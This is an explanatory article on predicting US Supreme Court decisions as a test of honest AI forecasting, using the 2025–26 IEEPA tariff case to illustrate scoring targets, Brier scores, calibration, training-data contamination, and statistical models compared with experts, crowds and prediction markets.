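# Predicting court decisions as a test of honest AI forecasting

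## What counts as forecasting a court decision

Court forecasting means predicting how a court will rule before it does. Lawyers do it for their clients every day. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) traces social scientists' attempts to do it by computation back to the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers now test it on large language models, the text-trained systems behind modern chatbots. Much of this work concerns appellate courts, which review lower courts' decisions. Appellate judges work from the record of the earlier proceedings, written arguments called briefs, and a short hearing, without witnesses or a jury. They may affirm the lower court's judgment (leave it standing), reverse it, or vacate it (cancel it), often with a remand, which sends the case back for further steps.

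Predicting court decisions has become a test of AI because the dates in a court case let an evaluator check, at least in principle, whether a model had to predict the outcome from evidence. If the case was decided before the model was trained, the answer may have been in its training text.

### One case from the lower court to the opinion

The litigation over President Trump's tariffs shows the stages. In 2025 the president imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" importation during a declared emergency. Five small businesses and twelve states sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court, and won. According to the history in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the main part of that ruling on 29 August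 2025, with four judges dissenting. From that day anyone could read the majority's reasoning and a dissent concluding that the statute authorized the tariffs.

On 3 September the government petitioned the Supreme Court to review *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections* by granting a writ of certiorari, the order by which the Court takes up a case. At least four of the nine justices must vote to grant the writ, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Supreme Court Procedures*. The case moved unusually fast, and the Court granted review six days later. In its public order, the Court set a briefing schedule but did not disclose which justices had voted to hear the case, or why. It also joined the case with *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which two other small businesses had won in the federal district court in Washington and had asked the Supreme Court to step in before any appeals court ruled.

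The parties then filed their briefs, whose dates appear on the Supreme Court's docket for *Learning Resources, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Donald J. Trump* (2025). The government filed on 19 September, the challengers filed on 20 October, and the government replied on 30 October. More than forty outside groups and individuals also filed briefs as amici curiae, or "friends of the court". The justices heard oral argument in public on 5 November. Their questions gave outsiders the first direct evidence of what individual justices thought of the case, and most observers thought afterwards that a majority doubted the president's power.

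After argument, the justices vote in a private conference that not even their clerks attend. The legal journalist Amy Howe, in *When will we get the tariffs ruling?*, put the likely date of the tariffs vote at Friday 7 November. The senior justice in the majority then chooses who will write the opinion, and drafts circulate. On rare occasions a justice switches sides after reading the drafts, and in a close case that can turn the dissent into the majority opinion. So a handful of people knew the probable outcome from about 7 November, fifteen weeks before the public learned the result.

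The Court published its opinion on 20 February 2026. It held that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, and it affirmed the Federal Circuit by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*.

### What there is to predict

Anyone scoring forecasts of that decision first has to settle what the forecasts were about, even though the decision looks like a simple loss for the government.

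The usual target is the disposition, which is what the Court does to the judgment under review. The Court decided *V.O.S. Selections* and *Learning Resources* in one opinion, with one reading of the statute but different dispositions. It affirmed in *V.O.S. Selections*. In *Learning Resources*, it vacated the judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit because the district court lacked jurisdiction, or the power to hear it. A forecaster asked whether the Court would affirm in each case could therefore have been right on one and wrong on the other, even with a correct view of the statute.

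Asking who wins does not solve this problem. The companies in *Learning Resources* lost the judgment they had won in the lower court but got the ruling they wanted. In *One Question, Two Tariffs*, Ryan Adler, who writes questions for the forecasting firm Good Judgment, warns against using the word "prevailed" in forecasting questions because lawyers litigate at length over what it means. Adler split this case into two questions, one on the "reciprocal" tariffs aimed at trade deficits and one on the tariffs aimed at drug trafficking. The Court could have upheld one set and struck down the other. The firm's forecasters gave the two questions different probabilities early on, and these converged only after oral argument.

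The exchange Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, bundled all the tariffs into one contract and defined what would count as a government victory. Under the full rules, reproduced on Solflare's *Will the Supreme Court rule in favor of Trump's tariffs?*, a dismissal on procedural grounds or a settlement would have resolved the contract to "No". A trader who expected the Court to avoid ruling on whether the tariffs were legal therefore had good reason to buy "No", even without believing they were illegal. As a result, the price measured something slightly different from the chance that the Court would rule the tariffs illegal.

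A third target is each justice's vote. A forecaster who predicts more votes correctly than another may still predict fewer cases correctly. For October Term 2024 (the Court names its annual session for the year in which it begins), Stiglitz reports that a model trained on Supreme Court filings got 74% of votes and 82% of cases right, while a website that pools human predictions got 80% of votes and 76% of cases right. This can happen because a forecaster who misses two votes in a unanimous case still gets the outcome right, while missing one vote in a five-to-four case can make the predicted outcome wrong.

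Reasoning is the hardest target to score, because somebody has to judge how close a prediction came. Six justices agreed that the statute gave no power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates decisions of vast economic or political importance. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Somebody who predicted that the Court would strike down the tariffs under the major questions doctrine would have been right about the result, but only three justices adopted that rationale.

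### Forecast dates, training cutoffs and leaks

The forecast date is the cutoff for the information a forecaster may use. Stiglitz sets it at the end of oral argument. An evaluator could instead choose the day the court agrees to hear the case, which would make the task harder because the forecaster couldn't use the briefs or the justices' questions.

A language model's training cutoff is the approximate date of the latest text its developer trained it on. If the cutoff is later than the forecast date, the model may have learned information that the forecast is not supposed to use. Leakage is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before the forecast is scored. The timeline below uses the tariff case, with a forecast date of 5 November 2025.

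| Date | Event | What became public | Danger for a forecast dated 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Federal Circuit rules | Majority and dissenting opinions | None |
| 3–9 September | Petition and grant | Filings, order granting review | None |
| 19 September–30 October | Briefing | Briefs from the parties and amici | None |
| 5 November | Oral argument | The justices' questions | None (the forecast date) |
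| About 7 November | Private vote | Nothing | An insider could know the likely result |
| November–February | Drafting | Commentary, market prices, the length of the wait | Later opinion and the delay itself slip into the inputs |
| 20 February 2026 | Opinion | Holding, votes, reasons | Web searches and case summaries give away the result |
| Afterwards | Commentary and coding | Articles, databases of past cases | Coded variables and training text carry the result |

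Suppose an evaluator runs a backtest in the summer of 2026, asking several models to predict the case as if it were still 5 November 2025. A model with a training cutoff of September 2025 won't have seen the argument, so the evaluator must supply the transcript. A model with a December 2025 cutoff may have trained on weeks of commentary on the argument, which would give it information from after the forecast date without revealing the result. A model with a May 2026 cutoff has very probably trained on the opinion or on news about it, which is training-data contamination.

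An older example outside law shows how much contamination can matter. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, describe how GPT-4, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of September 2021, solved most problems that a programming-contest website had published before that date and failed on later ones. A drop like that at the cutoff strongly implies contamination, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence against it, because a developer may have trained the model further on newer material.

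Even with an early cutoff, a model can get information about the outcome in other ways. If it can search the web, it may find the ruling there. The case description may also come from post-decision text, meaning anything written once the outcome was known, such as the judgment. The decision date can also be a clue, because unanimous rulings tend to come out sooner than divided ones, so a June date suggests a split. Stiglitz leaves decision timing out of the model's inputs for this reason, though earlier statistical models included it.

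A prospective test avoids most of these problems by recording forecasts before the court rules. Good Judgment's forecasters did this. By early February 2026, they put the chance that the government would lose on the reciprocal tariffs at around 80%.

### Accuracy, the Brier score and calibration

Was 80% a good forecast? The government did lose, so a simple count marks it correct, exactly as it would have marked 51% or 99%. Accuracy is the share of predictions that land on the right side, and it ignores how sure the forecaster was. The Brier score takes that into account. For *N* cases, with *p* the forecast probability of an event and *o* the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

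Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In three invented cases, three forecasters each state a probability of reversal.

| | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Reversed (1) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Case 2 | Affirmed (0) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Case 3 | Reversed (1) | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
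| Accuracy | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Brier score | | 0.153 | 0.301 | 0.222 |

All three have the same accuracy, since each predicted reversal every time and was wrong about case 2. A's score is the average of 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09. B was nearly certain of reversal in case 2 and scored 0.90 on it, which makes B's average worse than that of someone who said 50% every time.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. C said 67% in all three cases and two ended in reversal, so C is almost perfectly calibrated here. But C did not distinguish between the cases, and A scored better by doing so. B, whose forecasts averaged about 98%, looks badly overconfident. Three cases are far too few to establish any of this, and a single case can't establish anything. On the tariff ruling, Good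 Judgment's 80% forecast has a squared error of 0.04, compared with about 0.06 for the probability in the mid-70s that Adler infers from prices on Polymarket, a rival exchange. Adler attaches no importance to the difference.

### What makes a forecast honest

An honest forecast is a probability based only on information available at a stated date, with confidence that matches how often such forecasts come true. Any reasons given should be the ones that produced the probability. A forecast can fail this standard even if no one intended to deceive. For example, a contaminated model, one trained on text that reports the decision, may give a scholarly argument about the word "regulate" and then the right answer, even though the answer came from that text and the argument played no part. Such a forecast is not evidence that the model can predict court decisions.

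"Available" has to mean available to the public. By mid-November 2025, some people inside the Court could have forecast the tariff ruling very confidently without any forecasting skill. According to Solflare's *How many Supreme Court justices will vote for Trump's tariffs?*, the terms of Kalshi's contract on how many justices would side with the government bar anyone with material non-public information from trading.

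The reasons are the hardest part to check, because a Brier score uses only the probability and the outcome. A model might give a 70% chance of reversal only because the Court reverses in about that share of its cases (71% since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court cases, October term 2026-2027* (2026)), and then attach a paragraph of statutory analysis. The probability could be well calibrated, but a lawyer who relied on the analysis would be misled about how the model reached that probability.

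### Why evaluators use courts, and where courts are awkward

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a legal task is easier to evaluate when it has a clear correct answer and the relevant information is available. Supreme Court cases do well on the first criterion. The docket is known months ahead, the filings are dated, and the Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* lists every ruling by release date. The Court decides nearly every case argued in a term by early July. When arguments for October Term 2025 finished in late April 2026, the justices had heard 58 cases and 35 still awaited opinions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court set to release 35 rulings by July as arguments end*. An evaluator could have used those 35 cases as forecasting questions, with arguments complete and answers about two months away. AI forecasts could also be compared with those of the professional forecasters,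 traders and hobbyists who already follow the docket.

Court decisions meet the second criterion less well. The deliberations that decide a case are secret, so some uncertainty will remain however much a forecaster reads. The cases are also selected for difficulty, and often involve precedents or legal provisions that support opposite outcomes.

The Supreme Court also decides few cases. The federal judiciary's guide still says that the Court accepts 100 to 150 a year, about twice the recent number. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time in the long run would, through luck alone, score anywhere from about 64% to 86% in most terms of 58 cases. That range is wider than the gap between Stiglitz's model and the human crowd. Counting votes instead of cases gives nine times as many data points, but it helps less than that number suggests because the justices' votes in a case are correlated.

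Not every case ends in a clean affirmance or reversal. The ABA Journal, citing the Chief Justice's year-end figures, reported that the Court heard 73 cases in October Term 2024 and disposed of 64 of them in 56 signed opinions. Some of the others fit a yes-or-no question poorly. The Court dismissed cases involving Facebook, Nvidia and Labcorp as "improvidently granted", meaning that it decided it should not have taken them. This left the lower-court rulings in place without endorsing them. In a dispute over a religious charter school in Oklahoma, the justices divided evenly. A tie leaves the lower court's decision standing, so a data set would record an affirmance that no majority had voted for. An evaluator has to say in advance whether such cases count, because a rule chosen afterwards can favour one forecaster over another.

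Pooling many terms increases the sample size. Stiglitz counts about a thousand decisions since the term that began in 2010, enough to measure calibration with some confidence, but almost all of them predate the training cutoffs of current language models.

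## Statistical models of Supreme Court votes

Researchers built statistical models of the Supreme Court long before they had language models to test. The input to these models is a table with a row for each case or vote and a column for each coded fact, not news or court opinions. The outcome can leak into such a table in only a few ways, so these models are useful for studying how leakage works.

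### Classification trees and the 2002 term

In 2002 two political scientists and two law professors set out to forecast every case the Court would hear that term. Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, obtained predictions before oral argument from a statistical model and from a panel of legal experts. A shorter account by the same team, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, lists the six features of a case that the model used:

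- the federal circuit (the regional or specialist appeals court) the case came from
- the issue area, such as civil rights or economic activity
- the type of petitioner, the party asking for review, such as an employer or the United States
- the type of respondent, the party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued about the constitutionality of a law or practice

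The team chose these because they were available before argument and plausibly related to the result. The training data were the 628 cases that the same nine justices had decided since 1994.

A classification tree is a sequence of yes-or-no splits. An algorithm tries every available split on the past cases and keeps the one that best separates votes to reverse from votes to affirm. A common measure of the mix in a group of votes is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of votes to reverse. It is zero when every vote goes the same way. In an invented example, a justice casts 100 votes, 60 of them to reverse, so the measure starts at 0.48. The justice votes to reverse 42 of 50 liberal lower-court rulings but only 18 of 50 conservative ones. Splitting the votes by the direction of the ruling gives groups that score 0.27 and 0.46, an average of 0.36. If no other split gives a lower average, this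 one goes at the top of the tree, and the algorithm repeats the search inside each group. Without a limit, the algorithm would keep splitting until the tree simply reproduced the training cases, so the team kept the trees that forecast best on cases outside the data used to fit them.

The model's tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, is short enough to follow by hand. The National Institute of Justice's *Decision Tree for Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor* (2013) sets it out as four steps:

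1. If the lower court's decision was liberal, predict a vote to reverse. Otherwise go on.
2. If the case came from the Second, Third, D.C. or Federal Circuit, predict a vote to affirm. Otherwise go on.
3. If the respondent was the US government, predict a vote to reverse. Otherwise go on.
4. If the case concerned civil rights, the First Amendment, economic activity or federalism, predict a vote to reverse. Otherwise predict a vote to affirm.

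In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Sixth Circuit had upheld a law school's use of race in admissions. The team coded this as a liberal ruling, so the tree predicted at its first step that O'Connor would vote to reverse, but she voted to affirm. *Gratz v. Bollinger*, decided the same year, concerned undergraduate admissions at the same university. Its six features had the same values, so the tree had to make the same prediction, which was correct.

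The tree's prediction depends heavily on how a coder classifies the lower court's ruling. Take the Federal Circuit tariff case as an illustration, although O'Connor had left the Court long before it. The tree would predict reversal at step 1 if the coder called the ruling against the tariffs liberal, but affirmance at step 2 if the coder called it conservative because businesses had beaten a government regulation.

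The full model has eleven trees in two stages. In the first stage, one tree predicts whether the decision will be unanimous and liberal, and another whether it will be unanimous and conservative. If exactly one of them predicts yes, that is the forecast for the case. If both or neither do, nine more trees each predict one justice's vote, and the forecast is the side with at least five votes. About half of the Court's cases end unanimously, according to a lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare, so the first stage can handle many cases with only two trees. The trees predict the ideological direction of a vote, which is then converted into a vote on the lower court's ruling. For example, according to the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, the team's website, a predicted liberal vote on a conservative lower-court ruling becomes a vote to reverse.

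Some justices' trees also used other justices' predicted votes as inputs. The predictions for Rehnquist, Kennedy and Thomas, for instance, depended heavily on the prediction for Scalia, so a mistake about one justice could lead to mistakes about several others.

The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 51 of 68 cases (75%), while the experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time. It also correctly predicted 400 of 600 votes (67%). It did better on cases than on votes partly because it was relatively good at predicting O'Connor, Kennedy and Rehnquist, whose votes mattered most to the outcome. With only 68 cases, a model with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 84% could plausibly score 75%.

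The model missed some cases badly. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, it forecast a 5–4 reversal, but the Court affirmed 9–0. The question was whether a statute that let employees sue in state or federal court also barred the employer from moving a state case to federal court. Martin and colleagues suspect that such cases depend on particular statutory words and precedents, which none of the six features captures.

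This was an unusually clean test because, before argument, the team coded the issue area and the direction of the lower court's ruling from the petitioner's brief and posted its forecasts. It had two flaws. First, a bug in the code made the original forecasts differ from what the trees implied, and the team later replaced them. The bug did not affect the trees themselves, so the team could have corrected the forecasts without using any knowledge of the results, but the 75% figure comes from the corrected forecasts, and readers have to take the correction on trust. Second, the team left out eight of the 76 argued cases. Three were dismissed without an opinion, two ended in ties, and three were too ambiguous to code as affirmed or reversed. The team could not have known which cases to exclude until the decisions came out.

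### Random forests over two centuries

The 2002 model had a tree for each of nine justices, so when one of them left, it had no tree to predict the replacement's vote. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) wanted a model that would keep working through retirements, recusals and vacancies, and that they could test on almost all of the Court's history.

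Katz and colleagues used the Supreme Court Database, the standard source for quantitative work on the Court. Its cases run from 1791 to the present, and its founder, the political scientist Harold Spaeth, counts sixty variables for each case in its *Online Codebook*. Katz and colleagues took the identity of the justice, the parties, the issue, the court the case came from, what that court did and in which ideological direction, whether its judges disagreed, the month of argument, and the reason for granting review. Most of these are categories, so they turned each into a set of yes-or-no columns, such as 13 columns for the 13 possible reasons for granting review.

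They then derived further features:

- They grouped the more than 130 lower courts by circuit.
- They calculated each justice's past rate of voting to reverse, of voting in a liberal or conservative direction, and of dissenting, and how far these rates differed from the Court's.
- They measured the ideological distance between the lower court's ruling and the justice's past average.
- They recorded whether the Court heard argument or reheard the case, and how long it took to decide after argument.

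The result was a table of 1,501 columns and about 250,000 rows, one for each justice's vote in each case.

A random forest averages the predictions of many classification trees. The algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of the rows and considers only a random subset of the columns at each split. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. Trees grown on different samples fit different chance patterns, and averaging partly cancels their effects.

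The testing procedure matters more here than the algorithm. Evaluators call it walk-forward testing, and it works like this for, say, October Term 1980:

1. Train the forest only on votes from terms before OT1980.
2. Predict every justice's vote in every OT1980 case as reverse, affirm or other (a category that includes recusals).
3. Predict reversal of the judgment if enough of the justices' predicted votes favour it.
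4. Score the predictions, add OT1980 to the training data, grow five more trees, and move on to OT1981.

The researchers started a new forest when the Court's membership changed. They did not retrain within a term. They therefore forecast a case argued in January 1981 using a forest trained on data from before October 1980, although the Court would already have decided other cases since October.

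The model published in 2017 correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 cases and 71.9% of votes over the terms from 1816 to 2015. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2014) tested an earlier version on 1953–2013 in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, and it did about as well, with 69.7% of cases and 70.9% of votes. The 71.9% figure is a little puzzling, because the detailed results in the 2017 article imply about 64% accuracy across the three kinds of vote, or 70% with "affirm" and "other" merged.

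Whether 70% is good depends on how well simple rules do, and Katz and colleagues tested three. The first always predicts reversal. The second predicts whichever outcome has been more common over the Court's whole past. The Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history, so this rule still predicts affirmance, and it has done badly for the last half century. The third and strongest rule predicts the more common outcome of the previous ten terms. It got 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes right, so the forest beat it on cases by less than three percentage points over two centuries, though the researchers put the margin at nearly five over the last hundred years. They chose ten terms because that window worked about best in hindsight, which gave the rule an advantage no forecaster would have had.

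The average also covers very different Courts. The random forest beat these rules comfortably for more than a century, but its advantage shrank under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, and in some terms since then it did worse than always predicting reversal. That recent record is a better guide to current cases than the 70.2%, which mostly reflects decisions by justices who died long ago.

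### Boosted trees and the oral argument

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, used only cases from 2005 to 2015 and added 55 variables drawn from transcripts of the justices' behaviour at oral argument. One of their example decision trees splits cases by whether Justice Kennedy spoke a lot at argument. Unlike the two earlier teams, they predicted only which side would win, not individual votes.

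Kaufman and colleagues used AdaBoost, an algorithm that grows decision trees one after another and gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Suppose there are ten past cases with equal weight, and the first tree gets three of them wrong. AdaBoost raises the weight of each of those three from 10% to about 17%, so that together they make up half the total, and lowers each of the other seven to about 7%. The next tree can then achieve a low weighted error rate only if it gets most of those three right. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the trees, in which a tree with weighted error rate *e* counts in proportion to ln((1 − *e*)/*e*), so more accurate trees count more. Each tree need only be slightly better than chance. Kaufman and colleagues thought this suited the Court, where many facts about a case are slightly predictive and none is strongly predictive.

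| Inputs | Cases predicted correctly | Difference from always picking the petitioner (68.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court Database only | 60.6% | −7.4 points |
| Oral argument only | 72.5% | +4.5 points |
| Both | 74.0% | +6.1 points |

Nearly all the gain came from oral argument. With the database variables alone, the model did worse than a rule that always picks the petitioner. This fits the random forest's weaker results in the same period, and it suggests that the coded facts of a case are of very little use for predicting the decisions of today's Court.

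Kaufman and colleagues describe the improvement as about seven extra cases in a term of 80, although six percentage points of 80 is closer to five. They also claim nearly three times the gain of the random forest, but that comparison is invalid because they subtracted their own baseline, which covers cases since 2000, from the forest's accuracy over two centuries. The forest's baseline over those two centuries was the ten-term rule's accuracy of 67.5%, and the forest's margin in the years they studied was smaller or negative.

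### Training on the term under test

The 74% also comes from an easier test than the forest's. Kaufman and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, in which a researcher divides the cases at random into ten groups, trains the model on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until every group has been predicted. No case is in the training set and the test set at once, which is enough protection in many fields.

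Court cases come in order, though. Justice Kagan joined the Court in October Term 2010, so a forecaster at the start of that term had never seen her question a lawyer as a justice. Under random cross-validation, the model that predicts a case from that term has trained on roughly nine-tenths of the other cases from that term and the following five years. Its training data therefore includes how Kagan's behaviour at argument lined up with results that were still in the future.

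Stiglitz also notes that cases in the same term share influences, such as the administration's stance toward the Court, the public mood, and relations among the justices. Training on some of a term's cases therefore gives the model information that a forecaster would not yet have when predicting the others. The problem is worse when researchers predict votes and shuffle them individually, because the training set could then include eight justices' votes in a case while the model "predicts" the ninth. According to Katz and colleagues, an older vote model has this flaw by design because it needs some of the votes in a case to predict the rest.

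It is unclear how much random cross-validation added to the 74%. Stiglitz calls it a risk but gives no estimate. Kaufman and colleagues reran CourtCast, an earlier model based on oral arguments, and got a higher score under cross-validation than the 70% its creator had reported from a single split between training and test cases. But they had also given it more years of data and more accurate transcripts, so the rise can't be attributed to cross-validation alone. Comparing the 74% with the forest's 70% therefore doesn't show that boosting is the better method.

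### Features that arrive after the forecast date

Walk-forward testing controls which cases a model trains on, but it doesn't prevent the test case's own data from including information that wasn't available when the forecast was supposed to be made.

The clearest example is the time between argument and decision. Katz and colleagues included it as a clue to unanimity because nearly all of the ten fastest decisions in each of the three terms before they wrote were 9–0. They anticipated the objection that this delay is unknown until the Court decides, and replied that a forecaster using the model live would set the delay to zero at first, increase it as the weeks passed, and rerun the model for every pending case.

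A forecast that uses the completed delay between argument and ruling differs from an honest live forecast, which can count only the days elapsed so far. Forty days after argument, a forecaster knows only that the delay will be at least forty days. The finished database records the full delay, say 43 or 210 days, and a backtest that uses this number is scoring a forecast made on the eve of the ruling. Such a forecast can be worth having, but it shouldn't be dated to the end of argument.

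Kaufman and colleagues tested {Marshall}+, an earlier model from Katz's team, without features that become available only after argument, such as the month of the ruling. The model was much less accurate than its creators had reported. When Kaufman's team restored those features, its accuracy returned to roughly the reported level.

Stiglitz reran the 2017 forest on October Term 2024, training it on about 80,000 votes since 1946. The forest predicted 75% of cases correctly with all its features and 73% with only those known at argument. The always-reverse rule also scored 73% that term. Vote accuracy was 68% both times. Case accuracy dropped as expected, but the term had only about 56 cases, so the two-point difference amounts to a single case. The rerun of {Marshall}+ is better evidence that features known only after argument can matter a good deal. Still, a large effect in every model would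 be surprising, because knowing that a ruling will probably be unanimous doesn't by itself tell a forecaster which side will win.

Stiglitz also reran the 2002 trees without the links between justices, training them on all cases since Kagan's appointment. They got 72% of cases right, a little below the 75% from the original test, which used no late features.

### Variables that coders take from the opinion

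Removing dates and delays does not fix a less obvious problem. Some facts are public long before argument, but the Supreme Court Database's coders take them from the opinion, after the case is over.

Coders for the Supreme Court Database identify the subject of a case from the Court's own description of the dispute, according to the database's codebook. They also record the reason the Court gives for taking the case. That reason often appears only in the final opinion, which is why Narechania (2022), in *Certiorari in Important Cases*, read thousands of opinions to find out how the Court chooses its cases. In the tariff litigation, the order granting review gave no reason, so a forecaster on 5 November 2025 would have had nothing to enter for that variable.

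The Federal Circuit's dissent in the tariff case was public in August 2025, but the Supreme Court Database records a lower-court dissent only if the Supreme Court's majority opinion mentions one. The database's *Lower Court Disagreement* gives *McNally v. United States* (1987) as an example of a case where the disagreement went unmentioned. The column therefore depends on what the majority chose to write about, and a majority that agrees with the dissenting judge below may have more reason to mention the dissent.

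| Variable | Where coders get it | When a forecaster could have known the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The Court's statements about the case | Mostly from the petition and briefs |
| Reason for granting review | The reason the Court gives | Often only from the opinion |
| Lower-court disagreement | A mention in the majority opinion | When the lower court ruled |
| What the lower court did | The summary or opening part of the opinion | When the lower court ruled |
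| Direction of the lower court's ruling | Coding rules, at least one of which uses the direction of the Supreme Court's decision | When the lower court ruled |
| Time from argument to decision | The two dates | On the day of the decision |

The record of what the lower court did is probably the least worrying of these. Database coders follow the wording of the case summary or the opening of the opinion, and a summary written later should still describe an old judgment correctly. The direction of the lower court's ruling, liberal or conservative, needs more care because O'Connor's tree starts with it. In the Supreme Court Database, the *Lower Court Disposition Direction* label for some private-law disputes depends on whether coders could assign a direction to the Supreme Court's own decision. The label also uses the definitions of liberal and conservative from *Decision Direction*, where the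 label in three categories of liability case depends on what the Court did and who won.

Kaufman and colleagues knew that coders assign the issue area after the ruling, but they saw no way in which this would change the coding. In most cases they're probably right. A dispute about a police search is a criminal procedure case whichever side wins. But the label can depend on the ruling when the Court disposes of a case on a ground other than the one the parties mainly argued. If the justices had thrown out all the tariff challenges for lack of jurisdiction, a coder working from the opinion might well have filed them under judicial power, while a coder with only the briefs would more likely have filed them under economic activity. A model could then learn that cases labeled judicial power tend to end in a particular way.

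Some evidence suggests that these columns leak only a little about the outcome. If they revealed much, a model using only the database should do well, but Kaufman and colleagues' database-only model did worse than always picking the petitioner. This evidence is indirect, because a small leak could have helped a model that would otherwise have done even worse.

The coding also causes trouble for anyone forecasting a pending case, which has no row in the database yet. Stiglitz estimates that a team needs months to code each term, and the Martin-Quinn Scores (2025), which place the justices on an ideological scale, drew their October Term 2024 data from the database's 2025 release. A forecaster has to fill in the columns from the briefs, as the 2002 team did, and will sometimes choose a different label from the one a coder would later take from the opinion. A model trained on the later labels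 may therefore do worse on pending cases than it did in its backtest, even if all its training cases came from earlier terms.

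## Experts, crowds and prediction markets as benchmarks

A model's accuracy is easier to interpret next to the accuracy of people who predicted the same cases. But human benchmarks measure different things. A specialist's forecast is one person's judgment, a crowd's forecast combines many people's judgments, and a market price gives the most weight to whoever stakes the most money. A comparison with a model is fair if both sides answer the same question about the same cases, on the same date and from the same information. The evaluator should also avoid comparing one side's pooled forecast with the other's individual forecasts.

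### The expert panel of 2002

The 2002 contest between classification trees and legal experts came close to meeting these conditions. For the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, Martin and colleagues recruited 83 specialists, 71 of them academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert predicted up to three cases in their own field, and the project aimed for three experts per case. The experts received the lower court's opinion and citations to the briefs and could consult anything else they liked, but those assigned to the same case did not discuss their predictions. Before oral argument, each expert chose "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court and for every justice. They gave no probabilities, so their calibration cannot be measured.

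The experts made 171 forecasts on the 68 scored cases and got 101 (59%) right. People usually compare the model's 75% with this figure, which measures how often individual experts were right.

The experts' pooled accuracy is less certain because it depends on how ties are counted. The majority prediction was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21. In the other seven, only two experts had made a prediction and they disagreed. The pooled score is 66% if those seven cases are dropped and 59% if they count as wrong. Stiglitz quotes the 66%, but that figure covers only 61 cases, whereas the model's 75% covers all 68. The 61 cases were probably easier, since the experts split on the rest.

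The choice also affects the strength of the evidence. If the model and the experts were equally accurate, a gap as large as 75% to 59% would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. For the pooled forecasts, the chance is 7% if ties count as wrong, or 26% if a third expert is assumed to break each tie with the panel's usual accuracy. The 2.5% is too low because the calculation treats the 171 forecasts as independent, and experts on the same case tend to be wrong together. The contest is good evidence that a model using six coarse facts about a case could match specialists, and weaker evidence that it could beat them.

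The experts predicted 68% of individual votes correctly, slightly better than the model. They had the most trouble predicting Justice O'Connor's pivotal vote. They clearly beat the model on the eight cases about judicial power, most of which depended on narrow points of procedure. In *Breuer*, one of the model's worst misses, all three experts predicted the unanimous affirmance. Most experts said that the circuit a case came from and the identities of the two parties were unimportant to their predictions, although these made up half of the model's inputs.

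### The FantasySCOTUS league

In 2009, the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free fantasy league, open to anyone, in which players predict how each Supreme Court justice will vote. They earn ten points for every correct vote. According to FantasySCOTUS, players can make predictions until the Court releases its decision, and the site shows them the crowd's running totals in the meantime. Their predictions are therefore less independent than those of the 2002 experts.

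The format also doesn't record how confident players are, and the share who predict reversal can't be used as a probability. If every player thought reversal had a 60% chance, they would all enter "reverse" and the share would be 100%.

The FantasySCOTUS crowd correctly predicted 81% of 59 cases in OT2021, 75% of 56 in OT2022, 83.05% of cases in OT2023 and 76.36% of 55 in OT2024. Blackman's posts on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations to Bill Corteal, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2021* and *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*, report the first two results, and the same blog's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* reports the last two. The differences may be luck, since a crowd with a long-run accuracy of 79% would score between about 68% and 90% in most terms of 55 cases.

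Blackman opened the next season in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Oyez! Oyez! Oyez! The October Term 2025 of FantasySCOTUS* (2025), but he does not appear to have published the crowd's score for that term. In April 2026 he wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* that interest had faded and that he kept the league running mostly as a novelty for a dedicated group of players. He also thinks an AI agent would now predict cases far more accurately than his team's old algorithm, though he reports no test of this.

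Muzyka, the OT2024 winner, is a political science student, not a lawyer. He scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points by predicting 484 of 495 votes correctly. Luck probably contributed, since this was the league's best score. He told The Volokh Conspiracy that he relies mainly on oral argument and listens for questions that help an advocate, because justices rarely ask these of the side they vote against.

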